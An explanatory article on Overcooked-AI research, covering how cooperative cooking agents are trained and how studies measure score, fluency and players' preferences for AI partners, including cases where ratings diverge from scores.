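# What people think of AI partners in cooperative cooking games

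## The cooking game and the AI partners people play with

Overcooked-AI is a simplified research version of Overcooked, a 2016 video game in which players run a kitchen together. Two cooks make and deliver soup, and each delivery earns both of them the same number of points. A person or an AI agent (a program that chooses its own moves) can control either cook. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced the game in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* to find out whether agents that play well with other agents also play well with people. Researchers now use it mostly to study zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a new partner without practicing together first. In many of these studies, the players also rate their partners.

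### One round of the game

The kitchen is a grid. Some squares hold counters, pots, a serving window, or dispensers that never run out of onions and dishes, and the cooks walk on the rest. At each time step, cooks can move one square up, down, left or right, stand still, or "interact" with the square in front of them. Human players use the arrow keys and the space bar, according to the instructions in *CooT* (2025), which tests agents that learn to coordinate while they play.

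A soup takes three onions. Cooks can hold only one thing at a time, so they carry the onions one by one from a dispenser to a pot. The soup starts cooking when the third onion goes in, and it takes 20 time steps. A cook then fetches a dish, fills it with the soup and delivers it to the serving window. Both players receive 20 points, regardless of who did what. They keep making soups until time runs out, and the total is the team reward, or score.

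Each soup takes nine interactions: two for each of the three onions, one for the dish, one at the pot and one at the window. The rest is walking, which is when partners get in each other's way. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) specifies that two cooks cannot stand on the same square, and that if both try to enter a square at the same moment, neither moves. The game is also quick. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) ran rounds of 300 steps in one minute, so an agent could act five times a second and a soup cooked in four seconds. Their human players moved on few of those steps.

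Researchers vary the details of the game. Strouse and colleagues had their cooks make tomato soup. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), a study of what players prefer in a partner, gives 1 point per delivery instead of 20 and lengthens the round to 1,000 steps. Carroll and colleagues scored rounds of 400 steps, and some recent studies stop at 200. A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the length of the round and the points per soup.

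### Five kitchens

A layout is one kitchen map. Carroll and colleagues designed five, which have become the standard set. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe them most fully in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*.

| Layout | The kitchen | Could one cook do all the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small open room with a single pot, where the cooks easily bump into each other | Yes |
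| Asymmetric Advantages | Two separate rooms with two pots between them, in reach of both cooks. The left cook is close to serving and far from the onions; the right cook has the opposite problem | Yes, in either room |
| Coordination Ring | A tight ring-shaped corridor with onions, dishes and serving at the bottom left and two pots at the top right. Cooks who circulate in opposite directions block each other | Yes |
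| Forced Coordination | Two separate rooms, with onions and dishes on the left, pots and serving on the right | No |
| Counter Circuit | A larger ring around a long central counter, with onions, dishes, pots and serving on four different sides | Yes |

Only Forced Coordination rules out a solo effort, a condition that researchers call required cooperation. In the other four kitchens one cook could fill the pot, plate the soup and serve it while the partner stood in a corner, and the team would still score. Carroll and colleagues give a rough idea of how much. When they cleaned their recordings of human pairs, each about 1,200 steps long, they discarded games that fell below roughly what one person could have earned alone. They put that at 220 points in Cramped Room, 280 in Asymmetric Advantages, 150 in Coordination Ring and 180 in Counter Circuit, which is somewhere between seven and fourteen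 soups. (They also list 160 for Forced Coordination, where one person alone would earn nothing, so that figure must have some other basis.)

Two cooks can do better than one, but how they do so depends on the layout. In Asymmetric Advantages, the efficient arrangement is for the right-hand cook to load onions and the left-hand cook to deliver. Counter Circuit has a less obvious trick, in which one cook puts onions on the central counter and the other picks them up on the far side, which saves the walk around. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who is Helping Whom?* that passing onions is faster than working separately but fails if the partner never picks them up.

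The five maps are still in use. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tested an agent built from language-model reasoning on all of them. *OvercookedV2* (2025), a newer version of the game with several recipes and an option to limit what each agent can see, includes them too.

### The training objective

Most of the agents in this literature learn by reinforcement learning: they play an enormous number of rounds and gradually shift towards the actions that brought in more reward. An agent's policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For an agent with policy $\pi$ and a partner with policy $\pi_p$, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, define the expected return, here in slightly simplified notation, as

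$$S(\pi,\pi_p)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}R(s_t,a_t,a^p_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the kitchen at step $t$, $a_t$ and $a^p_t$ are the actions of the agent and the partner, and $H$ is the length of the round. $R$ is the team reward for that step, 20 if a soup goes out and 0 otherwise. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over chance, since the same pair will not play every round alike. In words, $S$ is the score that this pair can expect. An agent that trains with a whole pool of partners $\mathcal{P}$ maximises the average over the pool:

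$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_p\sim\mathcal{P}}\left[S(\pi,\pi_p)\right]$$

Neither formula includes how the human feels. Six soups in a round earn 120 points whether the player enjoyed the round or spent half of it waiting for the agent to clear a corridor. A player's irritation could matter only by changing the number of soups, and most training runs have no human player. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, note that from one agent's point of view the other player can count as part of the environment, which means a human partner can be treated mathematically like the cooking timer.

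Some researchers add small rewards to help an agent early in learning, but these are also for making soup. Strouse and colleagues, for example, give an extra point for each tomato in the pot. They acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that the agent will fit its partners' preferences, intentions or welfare.

### Why self-play was not enough

In self-play, an agent trains by playing with copies of itself. By 2019 this approach had produced agents that did very well against human experts at Go and other competitive games. Carroll and colleagues suspected that it would fail in cooperation, and they use two toy games to explain why. In both, the agent chooses its move as if the other player will make the best move. When the two are opponents, a human blunder gives the agent 7 points instead of the predicted 3. A blunder hurts both players when they are partners, and the agent gets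 1 point instead of the predicted 8.

To test the idea in the cooking game, they recorded pairs of people playing and trained two models on separate parts of the data to imitate the human play, a method called behaviour cloning. A new agent practised with one model and learned to score as highly as possible with it. This best response to a cloned human was later called behavioural cloning play, or BCP. The other model stood in for a human at test time. Self-play agents scored very well with their own copies but far worse with the stand-in, and struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated people. The BCP agent scored much higher with the stand-in than the self-play agents did.

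The same pattern held with real people, though less strongly. Sixty participants each played all five layouts with one agent. The BCP agent had a significantly higher average score than the self-play agent. It also beat an agent from an evolutionary form of population-based training, in which several agents practise with one another and copies of the best replace the worst. The BCP agent led in three of the layouts and scored about the same as the better of the other two agents in the rest. Carroll and colleagues guess that the gap narrowed because people, unlike the stand-in, learn an agent's habits and work around them.

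Those habits could be quite rigid, because the agents had trained only with themselves and had never needed to learn any others. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, so an agent would stand waiting for soup from that pot while the player filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, the agents relied on traffic flowing one way on a given errand, and when a human came from the other direction, they kept colliding until the human gave way.

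An agent's score with a copy of itself had turned out to be a poor guide to its score with a person, which gave later researchers a reason to test agents with people. Carroll and colleagues left open whether the cloned human had helped only because its erratic play exposed the agent to more situations, rather than because it resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, but conceded that enough variety might recover most of the lost score, and they suggested training a single agent on arbitrary layouts. Much of the work since then has pursued that possibility.

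### Partners since 2019

Strouse and colleagues developed Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which trains an agent with a variety of partners. It first trains 32 self-play agents from different random starting points and keeps a copy of each from the beginning, middle and end of training. The final agent then learns to play with all these copies, including the unskilled early ones, which prepares it for people who are still learning the game. With 114 human players, FCP agents delivered more soups than self-play or BCP agents, and their training used no human data.

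Other population-based methods change how the pool comes about or how the final agent uses it:

- Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP), from Zhao and colleagues, rewards the pool for varied behaviour as well as for soup. The final agent then practises more often with the partners it does worst with.
- Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), gives the practice partners hidden rewards of their own to represent human biases. The motivating case is a player who wants to cook only tomatoes and whose FCP partner ruins the soup with onions.
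- Cooperative Open-ended Learning (COLE), from Li and colleagues, grows the pool one agent at a time. Each newcomer practises especially with the members that coordinate worst with the others.

As Biswas and colleagues observe, the final agent in FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE alike learns primarily from team reward.

Training an agent with a population of partners is slow. Yan, Guo and colleagues report in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* that training a MEP agent for one kitchen can take more than 15 hours on a single graphics card, while self-play takes less than an hour. Their own method, E3T, doesn't use a population. The agent practises with a copy of itself that sometimes acts at random, and it learns to predict its partner's next action from what the partner has just done.

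*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) returns to plain self-play and varies the kitchen instead, which is close to the experiment proposed in 2019. Its program can generate up to 1.16 × 10<sup>17</sup> solvable kitchens. Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC) trains one agent with copies of itself across this range, leaving out the five standard maps for testing. In a study with 80 people on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, CEC agents outscored FCP agents that had trained on those maps, but scored lower than E3T agents. So self-play can produce a usable partner for people, provided that the agent cannot rely on routines that work in only one kitchen.

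Zhang and colleagues report that over 700 papers on zero-shot coordination have used Overcooked, and that almost all of them vary the partner but keep the kitchen fixed. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), varies both. It trains a pool of agents across many generated kitchens, then trains a final agent with that pool, again across many kitchens. In games with 73 people on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, CECP had the highest average score of the six methods they compared, including FCP, MEP and CEC. The objective is still expected team reward, but it is averaged over kitchens as well as partners, and an added term penalises the agent for failing to predict the kitchen's next state.

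## Fluency and preference, and how they are measured

The score measures how much soup a team made, but not how well the cooks worked together. To describe that, researchers use fluency, an idea from the study of robots that work beside people. *MAD-TN* (Isaacson, Rice and Boerkoel, 2019) quotes the roboticist Guy Hoffman's definition of fluency as the "coordinated meshing of joint activities between members of a well-synchronized team". Researchers measure objective fluency from the game record, for example by counting the seconds a cook spent waiting. Subjective fluency is how smoothly the player says the team worked. Partner preference is separate, since a player can find one partner perfectly smooth to work with and still want another.

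### Origins in a cart factory

In *Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency*, Hoffman and Breazeal (2007) had people build ten carts on a screen. The player put parts on a workbench, and a simulated robot fetched the tools to join them. One group's robot waited to see which tool it needed, while the other's learned the order in which the player brought the parts and began to fetch tools in advance.

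Players with the anticipating robot had a significantly faster best time for a cart than the other group, but their average time was not significantly better. The two groups differed far more in their opinions of the robot. On a seven-point scale, players with the anticipating robot rated its contribution to fluency at 5.7 on average, against 4.1 in the other group, and its commitment to the team's success at 5.0, against 2.8.

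Hoffman and Breazeal then searched the recordings for possible explanations for these ratings. The player and robot were both moving 32% of the time with the anticipating robot and 23% of the time with the other. The delay between the player putting down a part and the robot using its tool was 29% shorter with the anticipating robot. The time players spent waiting did not differ significantly. Hoffman and Breazeal made these comparisons after the fact, with usable recordings of only 27 people, and presented the measures as hypotheses for others to test.

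### Idle time, concurrent activity and delay

Later researchers also count the robot's own waiting time, which makes four standard measures. Isaacson and colleagues define them roughly as follows, with an AI agent here in place of the robot:

- Human idle time is the time in which the person is not carrying out any action.
- Agent idle time (usually "robot idle time") is the same for the agent.
- Concurrent activity is the time in which both are active.
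- Functional delay is the gap between the end of one partner's work and the start of the other's work that depends on it. It is negative if the second partner starts early.

An invented example shows how much these can differ between teams with the same score. Two teams each have 24 seconds left in a kitchen with two empty pots. It takes four seconds to bring an onion, four to cook a soup, four to fetch a dish, and four to fill the dish and deliver it.

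| Seconds | Team A, player | Team A, agent | Team B, player | Team B, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | Brings two onions | Waits | Brings two onions | Waits |
| 8–12 | Brings the third onion | Waits | Brings the third onion | Fetches a dish |
| 12–16 | Waits | Waits | Brings an onion to the second pot | Waits |
| 16–20 | Waits | Fetches a dish | Brings another onion | Fills the dish and delivers |
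| 20–24 | Waits | Fills the dish and delivers | Brings another onion | Fetches another dish |

Both teams deliver one soup and earn 20 points. Team B has a second pot full of onions when time runs out, but unfinished soup earns nothing. The fluency measures look like this:

| Measure | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Human idle time | 12 s | 0 s |
| Agent idle time | 16 s | 12 s |
| Concurrent activity | 0 s | 12 s |
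| Functional delay, from the third onion to the agent's trip for a dish | +4 s | −4 s |

Three of these measures overlap. If $T$ is the length of the game, $I_h$ and $I_a$ are the idle times of the human and the agent, and $I_{both}$ is the time when both are idle at once, then concurrent activity $C$ is

$$C = T - I_h - I_a + I_{both}$$

For Team A, that is 24 − 12 − 16 + 4 = 0. An agent that waits less will therefore usually raise concurrent activity too, so improvements in both measures are not independent signs of fluency.

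Isaacson and colleagues propose $I_{both}$ as a measure in its own right, along with resource delay, which is how long a partner who is ready to act must wait for the other to make the action possible. A cook who waits at a counter for an onion has a positive resource delay. If the onion sat there unused before the cook was ready for it, the delay is negative. They suspected that having to wait for a partner would be especially frustrating.

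Researchers usually take low idle time and high concurrent activity as signs of fluency, according to *Grip-that-there* (2021), a study of how people and a robot divide up work. The measures also depend on the task. In that study, the people and the robot were active together more often in the task that required more coordination, possibly because the robot was slower than the people and the other task gave them fewer chances to overlap. In the cooking game, an agent that paces back and forth may count as active, and a cook who stops to let the partner through may count as idle. People also press keys on only a few of the game's time steps, so researchers have to decide how long a pause must last before it counts as idling.

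### Whether people notice the timing

Hoffman later tested the four measures by showing people videos of a simulated person and robot taking turns at a task. As Isaacson and colleagues summarise the results, functional delay had the strongest correlation with how fluent the team seemed, and agent idle time and concurrent activity had no significant correlation with it. Human idle time did, in a surprising direction. Viewers found the team more fluent when the person waited more, according to Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023) in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, and Hoffman's guess was that they liked to see the person get a rest. (The paper is inconsistent here, since its closing summary describes the same finding as no effect.)

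Weiss and colleagues repeated the test with videos of a real robot. Each of the five sets of three videos varied one of the timings, or two that were hard to separate, and about 50 people rated each set on eight statements from Hoffman's questionnaire. In 33 of the 40 comparisons, the evidence favoured no difference between the videos, and in six of the other seven it was modest at best. The evidence was stronger in only one comparison, for the plainest statement, that the team "worked fluently together". People agreed with it more when concurrent activity rose from 28% of the time to 49%, but the time when both were idle fell in the same videos and could equally be the reason.

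These results are a poor guide to how players feel, because the viewers had no plans of their own for the robot to interrupt. Isaacson and colleagues had already suggested that an idle robot might bother a teammate more than an onlooker. The videos also differed less than real partners might, since the person was idle for 73% to 86% of the time in all the videos that varied human idle time. Even with these limits, idle time is no substitute for asking the player.

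### Asking the player

Most questionnaires consist of Likert items, statements that people rate on a fixed scale from disagreement to agreement. Hoffman's include "The robot was trustworthy" and "The robot was uncooperative", which is scored in reverse. Players can use items like these to describe a partner in some detail, but their ratings do not establish which partner they would rather have. Researchers can ask about that in several ways.

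One way to measure players' opinions of a partner is to collect ratings after each round, as Jha and colleagues did in their study of agents trained across many kitchens. The round is still fresh in the player's memory, and the ratings give some idea of how large the difference between partners is. But people use scales differently, so one player's 4 may be another's 5. A player who gives the first partner the highest rating also has no way to show that the second was better.

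In a forced choice, players say which of two partners they prefer, with no ties allowed. This avoids the problem that some raters score more generously than others, but it hides how strong the preference is. Someone who could barely tell the partners apart gives the same answer as someone who strongly disliked one of them. Players with no preference have to guess, which moves the result towards an even split.

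Players who have had three or more partners can rank them from best to worst. With four partners, this one question gives six pairwise comparisons. However, the player has to remember all four, and the ranking doesn't show how strongly they preferred one partner to the next.

Researchers can also let players choose a partner for another round and then have them play it with that partner. Players have more reason to think about this choice because it has consequences, but it is also harder to interpret. If payment depends on the score, a player may pick the stronger cook despite liking the other one more. Players may also pick a partner because its odd behavior made them curious.

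### From choices to utilities

When there are many partners, counts of who beat whom become hard to compare. The Bradley–Terry model turns them into a single scale. It gives each partner $i$ a number $u_i$, called a utility, and sets the probability that a player chooses $i$ over $j$ at

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}$$

Only the difference between utilities matters, so adding 5 to every partner's number would change nothing. If $P$ is the share of comparisons that $i$ wins, the formula rearranges to

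$$u_i-u_j=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Suppose players choose agent A over agent B in 75 of 100 comparisons. The odds are 75 to 25, or 3 to 1, and the utility gap is $\ln 3$, about 1.1. An even split would give a gap of 0. If the comparisons are independent, the margin of error on the gap is about 0.45 either way, so the true share of choices for A could plausibly lie between two thirds and a little over four fifths.

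If B leads a third agent, C, by another 1.1, the model predicts that A leads C by 2.2 and that players will choose A over C nine times in ten. If they don't, or if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, one scale cannot describe their preferences. A gap of 1.1 could mean that each player leans moderately towards A, or that three quarters of them would always choose A and the rest would always choose B. In the second case, no single agent will please everyone. Researchers have applied the model to people's choices between partners in a game of intercepting targets.

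### The MESH study

*Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2022) combined a forced choice with the score and both kinds of fluency. Its agents are now dated, but few studies make these measures so easy to compare. It tested an agent called MESH (Matching Emergent Strategies to Humans), which is based on the premise that human pairs organise a kitchen in a few distinct ways. In some pairs, for instance, each cook takes charge of particular tasks, while in others both do whatever comes next.

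To find these strategies, Zhao, Simmons and Admoni took Carroll and colleagues' recordings of human pairs and reduced each game to a sequence of tasks, such as picking up an onion or serving a soup. They used a clustering program to group pairs with similar sequences, treated each group as one strategy, and trained a separate policy for each. When MESH plays with someone new, it compares that person's recent moves with each policy's predictions. The policies that predicted best get the most weight in a vote on the agent's next move. The baseline was a BCP agent, which had trained with a single model cloned from human play.

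The players came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. Of the 148 who took part, 19 did not finish or had faulty data, and another four pressed fewer than ten keys in at least one round. The remaining 125 had an average age of 28. Each played all five standard layouts with both agents, for a total of ten 60-second rounds. The order of layouts and agents varied between players.

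After each round, players rated four statements on a five-point scale: that they and the partner coordinated well, that their coordination improved during the round, that the partner understood what they were trying to do, and that they could understand and predict what the partner was trying to do. The sum of the four ratings was the subjective fluency score. After both rounds in a kitchen, players had to choose which partner they preferred. Measures of human idle time, agent idle time and concurrent activity came from the game record. The preregistered hypotheses also mention functional delay, but the paper gives no result for it.

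| Layout | Soups served | Preferred partner | Concurrent activity | Agent idle time | Subjective fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | More with MESH | No clear preference | Higher with MESH | Lower with MESH | Higher with MESH |
| Asymmetric Advantages | No clear difference | No clear preference | Higher with MESH | Lower with MESH | Higher with MESH |
| Coordination Ring | No clear difference | Baseline | No clear difference | Lower with MESH | No clear difference |
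| Counter Circuit | No clear difference | No clear preference | Higher with MESH | Lower with MESH | No clear difference |
| Forced Coordination | More with MESH | MESH | Higher with MESH | Lower with MESH | Higher with MESH |

Human idle time was also lower with MESH overall. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni did not break it down by layout, because the effect did not vary significantly between layouts.

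Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make soup alone, is the only layout in which all the measures in the table favor the same agent. The paper does not report how many players chose each agent, but its test statistic implies that 86 of 125 chose MESH, a Bradley–Terry gap of about 0.8. In Cramped Room, players had no clear preference, although MESH did better on every other measure. In Coordination Ring, the same calculation shows that 79 of 125 players chose the baseline, although the two agents led to similar scores and fluency ratings, and MESH spent less time idle.

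Zhao, Simmons and Admoni suggest that the agents may have behaved too similarly for players to tell them apart. That could explain an even split, but not a significant preference for the baseline in Coordination Ring. It also fits poorly with the results in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, where players rated the two agents differently. A more active agent might get in the way in a narrow ring-shaped corridor, but the paper has no collision data to confirm this.

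Across the five layouts, the choice of agent affected timing much more than it affected the other measures. The paper's effect size, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.50 for concurrent activity and 0.54 for agent idle time, but only 0.16 each for soups served and subjective fluency. An agent can evidently become much busier without players finding it much more fluent or choosing it.

### What Cronbach's alpha shows

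Before adding up the four ratings, Zhao, Simmons and Admoni checked that they went together. Their statistic was Cronbach's alpha, which came to 0.92. For $k$ items with an average correlation of $\bar r$ between them, and about the same spread of answers on each, alpha is

$$\alpha=\frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

$\bar r$ and alpha are both 0 if the items have nothing in common, and both 1 if each player gives every item the same rating. An alpha of 0.92 with four items implies an average correlation of about 0.74, so players who rated one item highly usually rated the others highly too.

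The high alpha is a good reason to add the ratings together, but it isn't evidence that they measure different things. The third statement is close to perceived adaptiveness and the fourth to perceived predictability, but alpha would also be high if players who liked the partner agreed with every statement. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a general impression influences the answers to specific questions. Nobody can tell from the combined score whether MESH seemed more adaptive, more predictable or just nicer to play with.

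A questionnaire can have a high alpha even if it measures more than one trait. For example, a questionnaire might have four items about adaptiveness and four about predictability. If items on the same trait correlate at 0.8 and items on different traits at 0.3, the average correlation is 0.51 and alpha is 0.89. Alpha also rises with the number of items, so seven items need an average correlation of only 0.5 to reach about 0.87, the value that Jha and colleagues report for their seven ratings.

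To separate the traits, researchers would have to look at the pattern of correlations, not just the average. It would be better to change one trait at a time, for example by making an agent more predictable without making it more adaptive, and check whether only the matching rating changes.

### Other limits of the questionnaires

The games are short. Players in the MESH study spent one minute with each agent in a kitchen, which is enough to form a first impression but perhaps not to notice that a partner adapts, or to tire of its habits. Hoffman and Breazeal thought that even ten carts were too few, because some players needed several to realise that the robot was learning from them. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 studies of people working with AI, calls for research that follows teams over time.

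Players also learn as they go, which favours whichever partner comes later, so researchers usually vary the order. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016) compared three robots in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, using a Latin square, in which each robot takes each position equally often. This balances the effect of learning on average but does not remove it. A player who gets used to a rigid partner may keep working around the next one and never find out that it would have adapted. Small details of the set-up can also interfere. Hoffman and Breazeal displayed an all-time best score to motivate people but regretted it because players kept changing their strategy to chase the record, which made them harder for the robot to predict.

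Results can also depend on who takes part. Hoffman and Breazeal recruited 32 people through emails and posters at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who were not typical of robot users. Online recruitment has made samples larger and more varied, but paid online workers may want to finish quickly, which is the reason for the rule about ten key presses. Some samples are still small. Jha and colleagues had only 40 players in each kitchen, so they could easily have missed a modest difference in opinion.

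Results are difficult to compare across papers because the questions and rating scales differ. Hoffman and Breazeal used a seven-point scale, Weiss and colleagues a six-point scale with eight statements, and Zhao, Simmons and Admoni a five-point scale with four statements. Two papers can both report "fluency" when one asked about the robot's contribution and the other about the player's ability to predict the robot. *Intuitive and Efficient Human-robot Collaboration via Real-time Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2022) observes that there is no agreement on the best objective measures either. Kargarnovin and colleagues found the methods in their 104 studies so varied that they decided against scoring them all for quality on one scale.

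Long questionnaires also increase the risk of false positives. At the usual 5% threshold, a study that runs 20 independent tests has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result even if the partners do not differ. Researchers can compensate by requiring stronger evidence from each test, as Zhao, Simmons and Admoni did when they compared soups and ratings layout by layout. They do not mention a correction for the five preference questions, although the players' preference for the baseline in Coordination Ring would remain significant after one.

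## When preference follows the score and when it does not

A partner that helps make more soup usually wastes less of the player's time, so players might naturally prefer the partners they score best with. Several studies found that they do. In others, players clearly preferred one of two partners that scored about the same, or gave better ratings to an agent that scored lower.

### The Fictitious Co-Play study

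Strouse and colleagues tested Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) with 114 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific. They counted soups and also asked players which partners they preferred. Each person played 20 one-minute rounds, four in each of the standard kitchens. After every two rounds, players said which of the last two partners they preferred, and how strongly, on a five-point scale. They earned a base payment of $4 plus ten cents for every soup. The bonus averaged $6.74, or just over three soups a round. It was larger than the base payment, so players had a financial reason to welcome a productive partner.

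Each person played four rounds with each of five agents. These were FCP, a reduced version of FCP that had practised only with fully trained partners, a self-play agent, a BCP agent (trained with a model cloned from human play), and an agent from "population play", in which 32 agents practise together in random pairs.

FCP had the highest average score, and players preferred it to each of the other agents. For each comparison, the table gives the $t$ statistic, which is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error. Values above about 2 are significant at the usual 5% threshold.

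| FCP compared with | Lead in soups delivered ($t$) | Lead in preference ($t$) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 12.3 | 4.9 |
| Population play | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| BCP | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| Reduced FCP | 14.4 | 3.0 |

The two columns are based on different amounts of data (456 rounds with each agent, but only about 114 direct choices between any two), so it makes more sense to read down each column. In the first three rows, a bigger lead in soups goes with a clearer preference. The reduced version of FCP does not fit this pattern. It was probably the least productive partner, although its soup figure comes from a separate analysis, so the comparison is rough. Yet players rejected it less decisively than they rejected self-play.

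The preference for FCP over BCP is the weakest result in the table, with a $p$-value of 0.047. Strouse and colleagues adjusted their comparisons of soups for the number of tests but describe no adjustment for the four tests of preference, and this result would not be significant after one. FCP scored about as well as the other agents or better in all five kitchens, but players sometimes preferred a different agent in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination. The cooks in these two kitchens work in separate rooms and cannot bump into each other, so FCP's appeal may have depended partly on its ability to keep out of the player's way.

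Players delivered almost the same number of soups with BCP as with population play. FCP's leads over the two come from the same analysis, so the gap between them can be worked out from the table, and it is only 0.4 standard errors. Yet players significantly preferred BCP ($p$ = 0.003), which had earned them practically no extra money. Strouse and colleagues take this as evidence that it is worth asking players about preference as well as measuring the score.

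However, preference can follow the score in every kitchen and still favor one of two partners with equal average scores. Suppose BCP delivered one more soup than population play in each of four kitchens, and population play delivered four more in the fifth. Their averages would be the same, but a player who always chose the more productive partner would choose BCP in four of the five kitchens.

### What the movement and pot records add

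Strouse and colleagues also searched the game records for behavior that might explain the scores and preferences. People rarely moved. FCP moved on 35% of time steps, and in every kitchen except Forced Coordination it moved more than any other agent. They interpret this as a sign of good coordination, because a cook who keeps running into a partner spends more time stuck. Movement is only indirect evidence, since an agent could also wander aimlessly, but their interpretation matches what some players noticed. One wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the player moved.

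The agents also differed in which pots they used. For kitchens with two pots, Strouse and colleagues calculated the difference between the pots' shares of use, which is 0 when an agent uses both equally and 1 when it uses only one. People averaged 0.14, a split of 57% to 43%. FCP was close at 0.11, or 55.5% to 44.5%. All the other agents strongly favoured one pot, much as Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents had in Asymmetric Advantages, so they were little help to a player who filled the other.

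Both habits could raise the score and please the player, so it is unclear from them whether players liked FCP because it scored well or because of how it behaved as a partner. The use of pots also cannot explain why players preferred BCP to population play, since both agents relied on one pot.

Their training may be another reason. In self-play and population play, an agent practises only with partners that are learning alongside it, and these soon move almost constantly. BCP practised with a model of human play, which often stands still, so it may have been better at walking around a motionless player or carrying on with the next job instead of waiting. Strouse and colleagues do not test this explanation. If it is correct, there should be fewer collisions and shorter waits with BCP than with population play, even where the number of soups was equal.

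### Later studies in which players preferred the top scorer

Other researchers have also found that score and preference agree, although the competing agents were sometimes weak. In the first experiment in *Controllable Complementarity*, for example, the new agents scored higher and people preferred them in all but one kitchen, but they were compared only with agents trained by ordinary self-play.

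The alternatives were stronger in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, October 2026), which compared an agent called PIP with two others, GAMMA and GOAT. The study used a related game about making burritos and restricted each agent's view to a seven-by-seven window of squares, so it often lost sight of its partner. PIP keeps an estimate of where the unseen partner is and what the partner is likely to do next. GAMMA and GOAT had practised with a wide range of computer-generated partners but do not make these explicit estimates.

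Sixty-six people played with all three agents in random order and then ranked them by how easy they were to cooperate with. Players scored highest with PIP and ranked it first most often. They also rated it highest in all six survey categories, including how predictable and adaptable it seemed.

An agent that has lost track of its partner will tend to score badly and be hard to work with, so it makes sense that the two results agree. Players' answers about ease also don't show whether they would have chosen the same partner for another round.

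### Higher scores with E3T, better ratings for CEC

Jha and colleagues found the clearest disagreement between score and opinion in the cooking game. They tested Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), their method of training agents across many generated kitchens, with 80 people from Prolific. Forty played in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring, the two standard kitchens the researchers considered hardest. Each person played a series of rounds with different agents in random order, and each round lasted 200 time steps.

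The agents had very different amounts of practice in the kitchen where they met the players:

| Agent | Training |
|---|---|
| Self-play, FCP and E3T | 3 billion steps, all in the kitchen used for the test |
| CEC | 3 billion steps across generated kitchens, none in the test kitchen |
| Fine-tuned CEC | The same as CEC, then 100 million steps in the test kitchen |
| Self-play and FCP from elsewhere | 3 billion steps in a different kitchen |

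E3T, which practises with a partly random copy of itself, had the highest score. The two CEC agents came next, ahead of FCP and self-play. CEC's lead over FCP was significant ($p$ < 0.001). E3T's lead over the CEC agents may have been modest, since Jha and colleagues describe CEC as approaching E3T's performance and report no significance test comparing E3T with either CEC agent.

After each round, players answered seven questions about the partner. According to Zhang and colleagues, who later reused the questionnaire, the questions covered whether the partner adapted to the player, was consistent, acted like a human, got in the way, and was frustrating, whether the player enjoyed the game, and how well the partner coordinated overall.

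On these questions CEC did better than self-play, FCP and E3T. Players rated it the most adaptive, consistent and enjoyable, the best at coordinating and the least frustrating. They rated E3T less adaptive in both kitchens. The statistical evidence is strongest for the fine-tuned agent, which had significantly better ratings than E3T ($t$ = 3.12, $p$ < 0.01). Jha and colleagues do not explain how they combined the seven ratings for this test. If they counted each rating as a separate observation, the test would exaggerate the evidence, because players who liked an agent in one respect usually liked it in others.

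Jha and colleagues correlated every pair of ratings and grouped the ratings that went together. The average correlation was about 0.5, so one rating accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in another. They use the groups to identify what makes a good partner, but a halo effect could produce the same correlations. The analysis also leaves out the score, so it does not show how closely each player's opinion of an agent depended on the soups they made together.

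By objective count, CEC bumped into players less often on average than any other agent, including E3T. Jha and colleagues also noticed when they played with the agents that CEC was much better at getting out of the way.

### Why players might have rated CEC higher

Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC lost points by accommodating players. An agent that goes along with a player's poor strategy will make less soup, while E3T may focus too much on the score. If so, players would prefer CEC for the same behaviour that lowered its score.

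Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent brings an onion to the pot every 10 steps and a new player brings one every 30. They meet head-on in a narrow corridor, and one of them has to wait 10 steps for the other to pass. The team loses one onion (a third of a soup, or about 6.7 points) if the agent waits, but only a third of an onion (about 2.2 points) if the player does. The team will therefore score more if the player always gives way, although the player may find this infuriating.

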